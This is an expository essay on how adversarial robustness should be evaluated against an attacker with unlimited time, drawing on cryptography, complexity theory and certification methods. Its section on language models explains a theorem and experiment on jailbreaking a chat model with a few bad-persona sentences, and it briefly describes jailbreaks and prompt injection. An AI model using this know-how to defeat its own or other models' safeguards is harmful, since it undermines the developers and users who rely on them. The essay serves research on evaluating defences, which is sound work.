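# The attacker with unlimited time in robustness evaluation, and how worst-case bounds should be reported

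## What the unlimited attacker is and what a robustness figure claims

A robustness evaluation tests how a machine-learning model behaves when somebody picks its inputs to make it fail. The tester plays the attacker, searches for inputs that cause errors, and reports the share of inputs that the model still handled correctly. That share depends on both the model and how hard the tester searched. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that, whatever the reason for the test, evaluators should assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, one "who will spend whatever time is necessary to develop the optimal attack". Every real test stops after some number of hours, queries or dollars, which leaves open whether anyone can use this rule as written, and what a tester may claim about the attacks nobody tried.

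The guide's nine authors, from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, wrote it because evaluations kept going wrong. Researchers would propose a defence, run some existing attacks against it and announce success when they failed. Soon afterwards, somebody else would break the defence. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) explains the mistake with a toy cipher that shifts every letter forward by 13 places. An attacker breaks it by shifting every letter back by 13, so the designer changes the shift to 14. The known attack now fails, but the cipher is as weak as before. To discover this, a tester has to run an adaptive attack, which is what an attacker who knew about the change would try next.

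Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model produce a wrong output. In the standard case, an attacker alters the pixels of a correctly classified photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier changes its answer. Other cases include malware that evades a detector and an advertisement that an ad-blocker mistakes for ordinary content. For language models, the corresponding attacks are jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do what its developer tried to prevent, and prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the 2019 rule to these attacks almost unchanged. They argued that what matters is how a defence fares against the strongest possible attacker, one with no artificial limit on how much computation it can use.

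### Three reasons to want the worst case

Carlini and colleagues listed three common purposes of a robustness evaluation and said the rule serves all three. The most obvious purpose is security. People who profit from a system's mistakes will try to cause them, and a defender wants to know whether they can succeed.

Another purpose has no villain in it. Engineers may want to know how badly a system could behave in an unpredictable environment, and random testing answers that poorly when failures are rare. Take a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. The chance that it shows up at least once in a million random tests is

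$$1-\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{10^{6}}\approx 0.0009995,$$

or just under 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once, the tester would need about three billion trials. An attacker who steers towards failure might find it much sooner, and if a powerful attacker cannot find one, that is strong evidence that chance won't produce one either. This is a good argument for searching on purpose. It does have a price, which is that the search loses track of frequency: a model with one bad point near an input and a model with millions of them both fail on that input, and the worst-case score is the same.

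The third purpose is to compare machines with people. Classifiers match or beat humans on many ordinary image sets, while small adversarial changes can push the same classifiers down to random guessing, far below any human. The authors took this as a sign that machines and people reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways. The unlimited attacker fits less comfortably here. A tester can compute exactly how each pixel affects a network's output and cannot do that to a person, so the two sides of the comparison never face equally thorough attackers. (The authors did note that people working under time pressure seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples.)

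They argue for one rule across all three purposes because each needs "a sense of the maximum vulnerability" of the defence. That seems right for the rare-failure purpose but is more debatable for security, because a defender might reasonably care only about the attackers they will actually face. A few pages earlier, they wrote that the motive for a study should shape its method, and that a test of one spam filter against outsiders will look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision.

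### Actions, knowledge and effort

Every evaluation starts from a threat model, which limits even the "unlimited" attacker by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues argued that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a threat model, because either no experiment could refute the claim or any experiment could.

An attacker with no limits on its actions could flip bits in the network's stored weights, plant a backdoor during training, or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count the answer "dog" as an error. Every defence fails against that attacker, so the test would be uninformative. Researchers therefore fix an attack set, which contains all the inputs or actions the threat model lets the attacker use. For images, this is usually every picture within some distance ε of the original. Under the most common measure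 of distance, the ℓ∞ norm, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. An attacker with unlimited time must still stay within this limit. If a defence claims robustness to changes of size 1.5 under one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure may be worth publishing, but it does not break the claim.

The attacker's knowledge is a separate limit. An attacker with white-box access knows the model and its parameters, while one with black-box access can at most send inputs and see outputs. The 2019 paper follows Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), under which the designer of a secure system assumes that the enemy knows how it works. The designer may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and cannot be extracted by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does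 not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector. The principle allows very little to be hidden from the attacker. Whatever remains hidden is stated in the threat model, and a thorough attack does not reveal it through thoroughness alone.

The remaining limit is effort, which covers the time, queries, computation, money and skill that go into searching the attack set. This is the only limit that the "infinitely thorough" sentence removes. Carlini and colleagues applied it to gradient descent, in which the attacker repeatedly works out which small change to the input would hurt the model most and takes a step in that direction. They wrote that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 such steps but not 1,000. A year earlier, Carlini had written that "no reasonable threat model" would. The change from "no" to "few"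 is small, but it implies that a limit on effort could sometimes be legitimate.

The literature often calls ε a "perturbation budget", which is an awkward term because ε limits how far the attacker may change an input, not how long the attacker may search for the best change. The two limits are set separately, so an evaluation can allow only tiny changes and still give the attacker a month to search them.

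Existing taxonomies offer little help in separating limits on effort from limits on actions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has headings for the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but none for effort. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a framework for comparing attacks on image classifiers, separates the attacker's action space from the attacker's knowledge, but it includes computing resources under knowledge and records the number of queries an attacker has left as part of an information source. Queries are a borderline case. If a service can reliably cut every user off after 1,000 queries, the cap belongs in the threat model as a limit on actions. If the tester chose to stop after 1,000 queries, the cap is a limit on effort, and an attacker with unlimited time would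 continue past it.

### The number an evaluation is after

With the attack set fixed, robustness has an exact definition. Carlini and colleagues gave the usual one, the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the distribution $\mathcal{X}$ and $y$ is its correct label. The distance $\mathcal{D}$ and the limit $\epsilon$ define the attack set around $x$, and $L$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is on the altered input $x'$. For each input, the formula takes the permitted alteration that makes $L$ largest, then averages those losses over inputs. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the robust error, and one minus that is the robust accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) had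 earlier used the same expression as a training objective, searching for the model parameters that minimize it.

The formula has no term for the attacker's effort. The "max" covers every alteration in the attack set, including those that would take a century to find. The unlimited attacker is just a way of picturing this maximum as a person who finds the worst alteration in the set.

The average can be estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs, but the maximum is much harder to find. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and with ε at 8/255 (a common setting) each number can take up to 17 values. That makes about $10^{3780}$ permitted images around a single original, far too many to try. A gradient method can climb towards the maximum with little computation, but the surface has many separate peaks and the climb ends at a nearby one. Mądry and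 colleagues restarted such a climb from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the peaks had very similar heights. They took this as evidence that gradient methods would not find anything much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

There is also no known shortcut that works in general. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early program for proving facts about neural networks, classifies verifying even simple properties as NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even estimating the worst output to within a fixed error is NP-hard for networks only four units wide that feed their output back into themselves. These results concern the hardest cases, and many actual networks are easier. The *Reluplex* program proved several properties of 300-unit networks designed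 for use on aircraft. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verifying networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

### Bounds from above and below

So the tester replaces the maximum with whatever an actual attack finds. That substitution can only err in one direction. The attack returns some permitted input, the maximum is at least as bad as that input, and so the measured damage is never more than the true damage. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, wrote $L(\theta)$ for the true risk of a model with parameters $\theta$ and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ for the risk measured with a particular attack $f$, and gave a name to the difference:

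$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$$

A model has high obscurity when it has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. An ordinary test score is unbiased, so more test inputs bring it closer to the truth, but only a better search reduces obscurity.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, considers each input separately. If an attack fools the model on an input, the tester knows that the model can be fooled there, but if the attack fails, the tester doesn't know whether a different attack would have worked. An input should therefore count as a failure if any attack broke it. Suppose there are two inputs and two attacks, and each attack works only on a different input. Each attack has a 50% success rate, so reporting the best single attack gives 50%, but an attacker who tries both fools the model on both inputs. With $n$ inputs and $n$ attacks arranged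 the same way, the best single attack shows an error rate of $1/n$ when the true rate is 100%.

A certificate proves that no attack in the attack set changes the model's answer on a given input, so every certified input counts towards robustness however clever the attacker is.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs. The attacks succeed on 420 of them (counting any that the model got wrong to begin with), and a verifier certifies 350 of the remaining 580. The model's robust accuracy is therefore at most 58% and at least 35%. The tester doesn't know whether the model is robust on the other 230 inputs, where both the attacks and the verifier failed. An unlimited attacker would settle all 230. A better attack that breaks 100 of them would lower the upper bound to 48%, and a better verifier that certifies 50 would raise the lower bound to 40%.

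These bounds hold for the 1,000 test inputs. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a certificate proves nothing about inputs it doesn't cover, which are the ones a user cares about. If the 1,000 are a random sample, each figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way at 95% confidence, which is small compared with the 23-point gap between the bounds.

The gap can be large in practice too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, cut that to 18.50%. The leaderboard's maintainers then ran one of the four with 30 random starts instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.40%. All three numbers are correct as upper bounds, but the first was very loose, and a reader could not have known that from the figure alone. In *Scaling up the randomized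 gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), two attacks on the same digit classifier gave upper bounds more than 22 percentage points apart.

Papers often get the direction wrong. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, defined evaluation as looking for a defence's "lower bound of robustness" within a set number of attack steps. There is a charitable reading, on which the "lower bound" is the true worst case and the attack creeps down towards it. But the number that the attack prints is still above the truth, or equal to it at best. Part of the confusion probably comes from switching between accuracy and error, which swaps the words around. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), for instance, correctly treats attack results as lower bounds,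 because the quantity there is robust error. With the 1,000 inputs above:

| | Attacks show | Certificates show |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | at most 58% | at least 35% |
| Robust error | at least 42% | at most 65% |

According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a large part of the literature ignores the distinction. It matters because someone who reads that 58% is a "lower bound on robustness" will take it for a guarantee, when only 35% is guaranteed.

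### What "workable" could mean

Whether the assumption is workable depends on what one wants to do with it.

The unlimited attacker can be read as a rule for how hard to search. Under this rule, a tester can't stop because a real attacker would have given up by now, only because further search no longer improves the attack. Testers can check this by, for example, doubling the number of steps to see whether anything changes. Nasr and colleagues used the rule this way, saying that they wanted to learn whether a defence is effective and that how hard it is to break was a different study. They still needed a limit, because an attacker with literally endless time can try every encryption key and so defeat any cipher whose security depends on that search taking too long. They therefore exempted defences that would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not those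 that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. "Infinite" under this rule means "very large but physically possible", which leaves open the question of how a tester with a modest budget could tell that the search had gone far enough.

Assuming an attacker with unlimited time doesn't make a robustness proof any harder, because a certificate for every point in the attack set holds however long the attacker searches. Cryptographers mostly prove the weaker claim that no attacker with a realistic (in the jargon, polynomial) amount of computation succeeds. Mądry and colleagues had that model in mind in 2017 when they proposed security against attackers who use only gradients. Two of them, Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, later co-wrote the 2019 guide, which assumes an attacker with no such restriction.

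The assumption is false of real attackers, and the open question is how much harm the exaggeration does. It could lead a defender to discard a measure that would have stopped every actual attacker. Goodfellow, who co-authored the 2019 guide three months later, wrote that real attackers "may not be so powerful". His example was an attacker who has a perfect copy of the model but learns only at the last moment which input to alter. The guide similarly mentions in passing that few people have much financial reason to attack self-driving cars. Its checklist also says that when security is the motive, the threat model should describe an adversary who could plausibly exist.

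## What theory says about unlimited and limited attackers

Cryptographers have studied attackers with unlimited time since the 1940s. Such an attacker could break almost every cipher in daily use, but cryptographers still recommend these ciphers because they can estimate how long an attack would take. They also found that their own definitions counted attacks nobody could ever carry out.

### A cipher that survives unlimited time

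In 1949, Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, asked how secure a cipher is against an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower" to analyse intercepted messages. He assumed that the enemy knows the cipher and lacks only the key. His strictest standard was perfect secrecy, under which an intercepted ciphertext $E$ leaves the enemy's probability for every message $M$ exactly where it was before:

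$$P(M\mid E)=P(M)$$

The one-time pad, which Shannon called the Vernam system, meets this standard. The sender and receiver share a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit where the pad has a 1, leaves the rest unchanged, and never uses that pad again. Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the enemy intercepts a 0. If the pad bit was 0, the message was no, and if it was 1, the message was yes. Both pads are equally likely, so the enemy knows no more than before. With a longer message, an enemy who tries every pad gets every possible text of that length and has no way to tell which one was sent.

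Shannon also proved that this guarantee requires at least as many keys as possible messages. Under perfect secrecy, any ciphertext the enemy sees could have come from any message. Each message therefore needs a key that turns it into that ciphertext, and these keys must all differ, or the receiver couldn't tell the messages apart. A gigabyte of arbitrary data thus needs a gigabyte of pad, delivered in advance by a safe route. Shannon thought this was worth doing for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or when there are only a few possible messages.

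Most other ciphers reuse a short key, and an attacker with unlimited time can break them once they have encrypted enough text. In a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, only one sensible reading remains after about 30 letters of English. From then on, the attacker has enough information to recover the message, and only the work required to do so protects it.

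A substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, one for each way to rearrange the alphabet. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need about three trillion years to find the right one. (He took 26! to be about $2\times10^{26}$, but it is about $4\times10^{26}$, which gives six trillion years.) Yet people solve these ciphers for fun by counting which letters are common. Shannon explained that a good test rules out many keys at once, and that 88 tests would be enough if each could halve the keys that remain. The time needed to try every key is therefore only an upper limit on the attacker's work, just as an attack on a classifier gives only an upper limit on its robustness.

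He saw two ways for a designer to gain confidence that no shortcut exists. The designer can study the known attacks and build the cipher to resist a generalised version of them, or can design it so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. Later cryptographers have relied on both.

### Attackers with limited computation

*Cryptography*, an introductory textbook, informally defines a system as computationally secure if the best possible algorithm for breaking it needs too many operations to be feasible. Theorists usually make "feasible" precise by letting the key grow. If the key has $n$ bits, the attacker may run any algorithm whose running time stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, and the attacker's chance of success must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of $n$. Trying all $2^n$ keys takes exponential time, which exceeds the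 limit. This polynomial-time definition is appealing partly because it works for any ordinary type of computer. But it describes what happens as keys get longer, so it implies nothing definite about the security of a 128-bit key.

Concrete security fixes the key length and gives the attacker's chance of success as a function of time and queries. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, set out the usual form:

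$$\text{Insecurity}(t,q)=\max_{A}\,\Pr[A\text{ breaks the system}]$$

The maximum covers every algorithm $A$ that runs for at most time $t$ and makes at most $q$ queries. AES is a standard cipher that cryptographers have studied intensively. For its 128-bit version, Bernstein and Lange quoted a conjecture by the cryptographers Bellare and Rogaway that the attacker's advantage is at most

$$c_1\cdot\frac{t/T_{\text{AES}}}{2^{128}}+c_2\cdot\frac{q}{2^{128}}$$

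Here $T_{\text{AES}}$ is the time one encryption takes, so $t/T_{\text{AES}}$ is roughly the number of keys the attacker can try, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. There are $2^{128}\approx3.4\times10^{38}$ keys. At $10^{18}$ guesses a second, trying them all would take

$$\frac{3.4\times10^{38}}{10^{18}\times3.16\times10^{7}}\approx1.1\times10^{13}\text{ years},$$

or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Somebody who ran the same machine for a single year would find the key with a probability of about one in ten trillion. The known shortcuts hardly change this. Gstir and Schläffer measured one of them, the biclique attack, and found it only marginally faster than trying every key.

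A tester with a limited budget would like to make a claim of this kind about a classifier, giving the probability that an attack succeeds within a given number of hours and queries. Cryptographers can make such a claim about AES because many people have tried hard to refute the conjecture and failed. Bernstein and Lange pointed out that this scrutiny only works if it is concentrated. It is reasonable to ask analysts to spend years on AES, but not on each of the hundreds of protocols that use it, so designers prove that breaking their protocol would mean breaking AES. For one method of authenticating messages, the proof and the conjecture together imply that an attacker with $2^{100}$ bit operations and $2^{50}$ message blocks succeeds with probability at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

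Machine learning has no equivalent of AES. Each new model has its own weaknesses, and its developer often replaces it before anyone has studied it for long.

### Attacks that exist but nobody can find

Both definitions take a maximum over all algorithms, including those that nobody could write down. Hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint, show the problem most clearly. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, and a forger who had one could pass off one file as the other. SHA-1, a once widely used hash function, produces 160-bit fingerprints. There are $2^{160}$ possible fingerprints but $2^{161}-1$ strings of at most 160 bits, so at least two of those strings must collide.

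A very fast attack on SHA-1 has always existed, because some tiny program prints two colliding strings. The only difficulty, Rogaway (2007) wrote in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, is that "us human beings might not know any such pair". No fixed hash function can therefore be secure under a definition that covers all algorithms. Theorists had avoided this problem by imagining that the designers drew the function at random from a large family, so that nobody could prepare a program in advance. Rogaway objected that NIST, which published SHA-1, had never indicated that it did this.

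Rogaway proposed changing what the theorems prove. The conventional theorem is that if an effective attack on a protocol exists, so does an effective way to find collisions. This is worthless for a fixed hash function, because a program that prints a collision always exists mathematically, even if nobody knows how to write it. Rogaway instead gave an explicit recipe for turning any attack on the protocol into a collision. Anyone who knows how to break the protocol then also knows how to find a collision, so the protocol is safe as long as nobody can find one. This guarantee depends on what people know, which can change, as it did in 2017 when researchers published the first collision for SHA-1.

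Bernstein and Lange showed that the same gap exists in the definitions for ciphers. Their attack on AES uses a method that originated with the cryptographer Martin Hellman. The attacker starts from some key, encrypts a fixed block with it, uses the slightly altered result as the next key, and repeats this about $2^{43}$ times, storing only the end of the chain. After building many chains, the attacker takes the target's ciphertext and runs the same process forward until it reaches a stored endpoint. Recomputing that chain from its start reveals the key. With enough tables, the final search takes about $2^{85}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$, but building the tables takes about as many encryptions as trying every key.

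The ordinary attack on P-256, a standard elliptic curve for public-key cryptography, takes about $2^{128}$ steps. With a suitable table, their attack takes about $2^{86}$, but computing the table takes about $2^{170}$ steps, about four trillion times the work of the ordinary attack.

The standard definitions of security count the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it. By those definitions, AES and P-256 both fall well short of their advertised security. Bernstein and Lange stressed that this poses no real danger to users, and they proposed two changes to the definitions. One is to include the area of the hardware as well as its running time. The attacks on AES and P-256 use large tables, which need large chips, so counting area removes essentially all the benefit of the tables. The other change is to require that somebody could construct the attack.

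A rule that fails a system whenever a successful attack exists can fail a system that nobody can break in practice. The worst-case loss used for classifiers can do the same, because it ignores how long the worst alteration would take to find. A robust accuracy of zero can therefore be correct even if nobody ever manages to fool the model.

There is a case for not counting precomputation, though, because attackers share their tools. If one person spends a month finding a jailbreak and posts it online, the next user can apply it without repeating the search, and a definition that ignores the search effort describes this second user quite well. Whether to count the effort of finding an attack depends on who does the search and how many people use the result.

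### How hard attack and defence are for neural networks

Learning theorists readily adopted the unlimited attacker. *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defined a classifier's risk by the same worst-case loss, so an adversary's strength depends on the size of its attack set rather than on how long it searches. The paper proved that, for classifiers that divide the space with a flat boundary, facing this adversary doesn't raise the number of training examples a learner needs. Assuming an unlimited attacker makes such proofs easier because theorists don't have to specify what the attacker can compute.

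Computing the worst input is much harder. *Reluplex*, by Katz and colleagues, proved the NP-completeness result for networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A problem is in NP if one can quickly check a proposed solution, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) narrowed the *Reluplex* result to the case that matters for robustness, proving that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within distance ε of a given input.

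Their proof turns logical formulas into networks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A ReLU unit can compute "A and B" as $\max(a+b-1,\,0)$, and "not A" is $1-a$, so a network can compute any logical formula. Suppose the attacker starts from an input that makes the formula false, and the attack set covers every combination of true and false. An adversarial example is then a combination that makes the formula true (the full proof also handles values between 0 and 1). A fast attack that never missed would quickly find such a combination for every formula that has one, and no one knows how to do that.

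The defender has a harder job on paper. An attacker needs a single alteration that works, while somebody training a robust network needs parameters for which every permitted alteration fails:

| Task on one input | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Does some permitted alteration change the answer? | NP-complete |
| Certify | Do all permitted alterations leave the answer alone? | coNP-complete |
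| Train | Are there parameters for which all permitted alterations leave the answer alone? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

The class Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if a machine could answer any NP question instantly. Most researchers believe it is strictly harder than NP. Marro and Lombardi suggested that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking published defences.

The theorem may help explain the failures, but it concerns worst cases, and its proof uses networks chosen without regard to whether anyone would train them. An ordinary network whose final weights are all zero gives the same answer to every input and is therefore perfectly robust, so the hard cases must be ones where the rules for valid parameters exclude such a network. The careless testing that Carlini and colleagues complained about is a simpler explanation for many of the failures.

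The NP-completeness of attack also gives a defender little assurance. On small image classifiers, Marro and Lombardi ran seven ordinary attacks and compared the best result for each input with the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. On average, the best result overestimated that distance by only 2% to 5%. An attacker faces the networks that people actually train, and on small ones, at least, standard heuristics come close to finding the nearest adversarial example.

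Marro and Lombardi also described a defence that reverses the asymmetry. It runs an attack on every input to measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the attack is exact, no alteration within the distance the defence is designed for can fool it, and finding a larger one that fools it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. However, the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

### Classifiers that only an unlimited attacker can fool

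Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that, for at least some tasks, a designer can deliberately use hard problems to defend a classifier, as cryptographers do. They started with any classifier that rarely errs on ordinary inputs but can often be fooled by small alterations, and attached a short digital signature to every example. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input as tampered with if the check fails.

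An attacker who alters the example now needs a valid signature for the altered version. An attacker with limited computation can't forge one, so the error rate stays the same as on ordinary inputs. With unlimited time, an attacker can try every possible short signature until one passes, which leaves the classifier about as vulnerable as the original. In the full construction, each example also carries its own public key, encoded with an error-correcting code so that an attacker would have to change a large part of the example to substitute a different key.

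A classifier can't always reject suspicious inputs. A self-driving car, for example, has to respond to a traffic sign. For such cases, Garg and colleagues built a yes-or-no task in which the classifier must always answer. Attackers with limited computation almost never fool it, but those with unlimited computation raise its error rate to about one half, the same as random guessing.

A tester who applied the 2019 rule strictly would report that the signatures achieve nothing. Nasr and colleagues avoided that mistake by exempting defences that nobody has the computing power to break. It's less clear how often the exemption will matter. Nobody signs the scene in front of a camera, and if the camera signs its own pictures, an attacker can put a sticker on the stop sign and still get a valid signature. Garg and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks might look ad hoc, and left open whether anything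 similar can work for practical problems such as image classification.

The approach also cannot get far on some tasks. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) considers inputs whose features are statistically independent. If a classifier has a constant error rate on such inputs before any attack, a polynomial-time attack can find adversarial examples by changing a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the total number of features. With 10,000 features, that means some multiple of 100. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so the theorem doesn't settle the case of images.

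Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If a classifier is harder to fool for limited attackers than for unlimited ones, and one can efficiently generate examples of its task, then one can also generate logic puzzles that almost certainly have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve. A gap between the two kinds of attacker can therefore exist only if such hard problems do. They proposed that researchers develop certificates against limited attackers, because the existing ones all rule out unlimited attackers and may understate how safe a model is in practice.

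### Long prompts and language models

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proved, under several assumptions, something close to the popular claim that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, however small, a long enough prompt will bring the bad behaviour out.

They treated the model as a probability distribution over text and gave every sentence a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then supposed that the distribution is a mixture of two parts:

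$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

We can treat the model's text as the work of one of two writers, a bad one ($P_-$) and a good one ($P_+$), where $\alpha$ is the probability, before any prompt, that the bad one is writing. The prompt is evidence about which one is writing. Suppose that each sentence drawn from the bad writer raises the log odds in the bad writer's favour by at least $\beta$ on average. After $k$ such sentences, the odds have grown from roughly $\alpha$ to at least roughly $\alpha e^{\beta k}$. With enough such sentences, the odds favour the bad writer however small $\alpha$ is, and the model continues as the bad writer would.

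The theorem also requires the bad writer's average score to be at most some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. A prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is then enough to bring the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. Take $\alpha$ as one in a billion, $\beta$ as 10 and $\epsilon$ as 0.1, and the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences suffice. If further training made the bad writer a million times rarer, the attacker would need four.

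Other precautions help little more in this framework. A protective instruction at the start of the conversation lengthens the prompt the attacker needs roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Drawing $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences, or less than one sentence for a thousand answers at the same $\beta$. In a multi-turn conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good writer, so the attacker has to write more.

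Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. On a set of statements about agreeableness, the chat model lost its trained behaviour after about three sentences, as they had predicted. If their assumptions hold, the attacker doesn't need unlimited time, because the proof, unlike the tables for P-256, comes with a practical method.

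The theorem depends heavily on the two-writer assumption, however. Imagine a model that ignores its prompt and produces a bad sentence one time in a thousand, at random. It has a non-zero probability of behaving badly, but no prompt can raise that probability. The theorem doesn't cover this model because it contains no writer who stays bad. The chance of an unbroken run of bad sentences shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. A model that reliably returns to good behaviour after a stretch of bad text would also fall outside the theorem, for a similar reason. Real models do respond to their prompts, but whether they behave enough like a fixed mixture for the theorem to apply is an empirical question that Wolf and colleagues left for future work.

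They also assumed that the model's weights are frozen and that its developer doesn't intervene in its internal workings while it runs, and they acknowledged that scoring behaviour one sentence at a time is a simplification. The experiments also test a fairly undemanding case, since disagreeable sentences are easy to find. An attacker who wants dangerous technical instructions may need prompt text from a writer who already gives such instructions, and would then have less use for the jailbreak.

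Developers can also put separate filters around a model, but other proofs, which rest on cryptographic assumptions, show limits on what any efficient input filter can guarantee.

### The conjectures underneath

Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break or that digital signatures are hard to forge. Nobody has even proved that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. That question was still open in late November 2026. Proving that P and NP differ, as expected, wouldn't be enough for cryptography, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in nearly all the cases that come up, and a cipher needs keys that are hard to find almost every time.

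If P equaled NP, most of the distinctions above would disappear. Finding the nearest adversarial example would take polynomial time, and so would robust training in Marro and Lombardi's sense, although a polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow to use. The classifiers that Garg and colleagues protected with signatures would lose their advantage over unprotected ones.

Without a proof that a problem is hard, confidence in its hardness comes from people having tried and failed to solve it. AI systems have now begun to produce cryptanalytic results too, so any statement about the best known attack needs a date. The guarantees of the one-time pad and of a neural network's robustness certificate need no date, because they don't depend on which attacks are known.

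## What certificates prove against every permitted attack

Certification is the only kind of robustness evaluation that can assume an attacker with unlimited time without extra work, because a proof already covers every input in the attack set. The defender's computing budget still limits how many inputs get a certificate and how strong each certificate is.

Researchers mostly produce certificates either by working out how every permitted input could affect the values inside the network, or by adding random noise to the input and using known mathematical results about noise.

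### Following every permitted input through a network

To certify an input, a verifier has to show that the correct class stays ahead of its rivals whatever the attacker does. Take a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are the changes an attacker makes to two pixels. Each can be anything from −1 to 1. The network has two ReLU neurons,

$$h_1=\max(x_1+x_2,\,0),\qquad h_2=\max(x_1-x_2,\,0),$$

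and the correct class leads its only rival by $m=2.5-h_1-h_2$. If the attacker changes nothing, the lead is 2.5. The verifier has to prove that $m$ stays positive over the whole square of possible changes, which contains infinitely many points.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each step of the calculation. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and the lead is at least $2.5-2-2=-1.5$. This bound is valid, but it doesn't rule out a wrong answer, because it allows the lead to be negative. It is loose because it combines the maximum outputs of both neurons, which can't occur together, since the first needs $x_2=1$ and the second needs $x_2=-1$.

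Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It covers the bent shape of a ReLU with a straight line: for any $z$ between −2 and 2, $\max(z,0)\le z/2+1$. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

$$h_1+h_2\;\le\;\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the lead is now at least −0.5. That is better but still not a proof.

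Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1+x_2$ is negative or zero, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so the lead is at least 0.5. If $x_1+x_2$ is positive, the first neuron outputs exactly $x_1+x_2$, but the line over the second neuron is still too loose, and the bound stays at −0.5. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on the sign of $x_1-x_2$. If $x_1-x_2$ is positive, the outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If not, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 2. The lead is at least 0.5 either way, so the network is certified on this input. If the lead had started at 1.5 instead of 2.5, the same search would have found an input that fools the network.

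A verifier may have to check up to $2^n$ cases for a network with $n$ neurons of undecided sign, which is how the NP-completeness of verification becomes a problem in practice. Good bounds settle most cases early, but when they don't, the verifier runs out of time and the input goes uncertified. This can make the model look less robust than it is, whereas an attack that stops early can make it look more robust.

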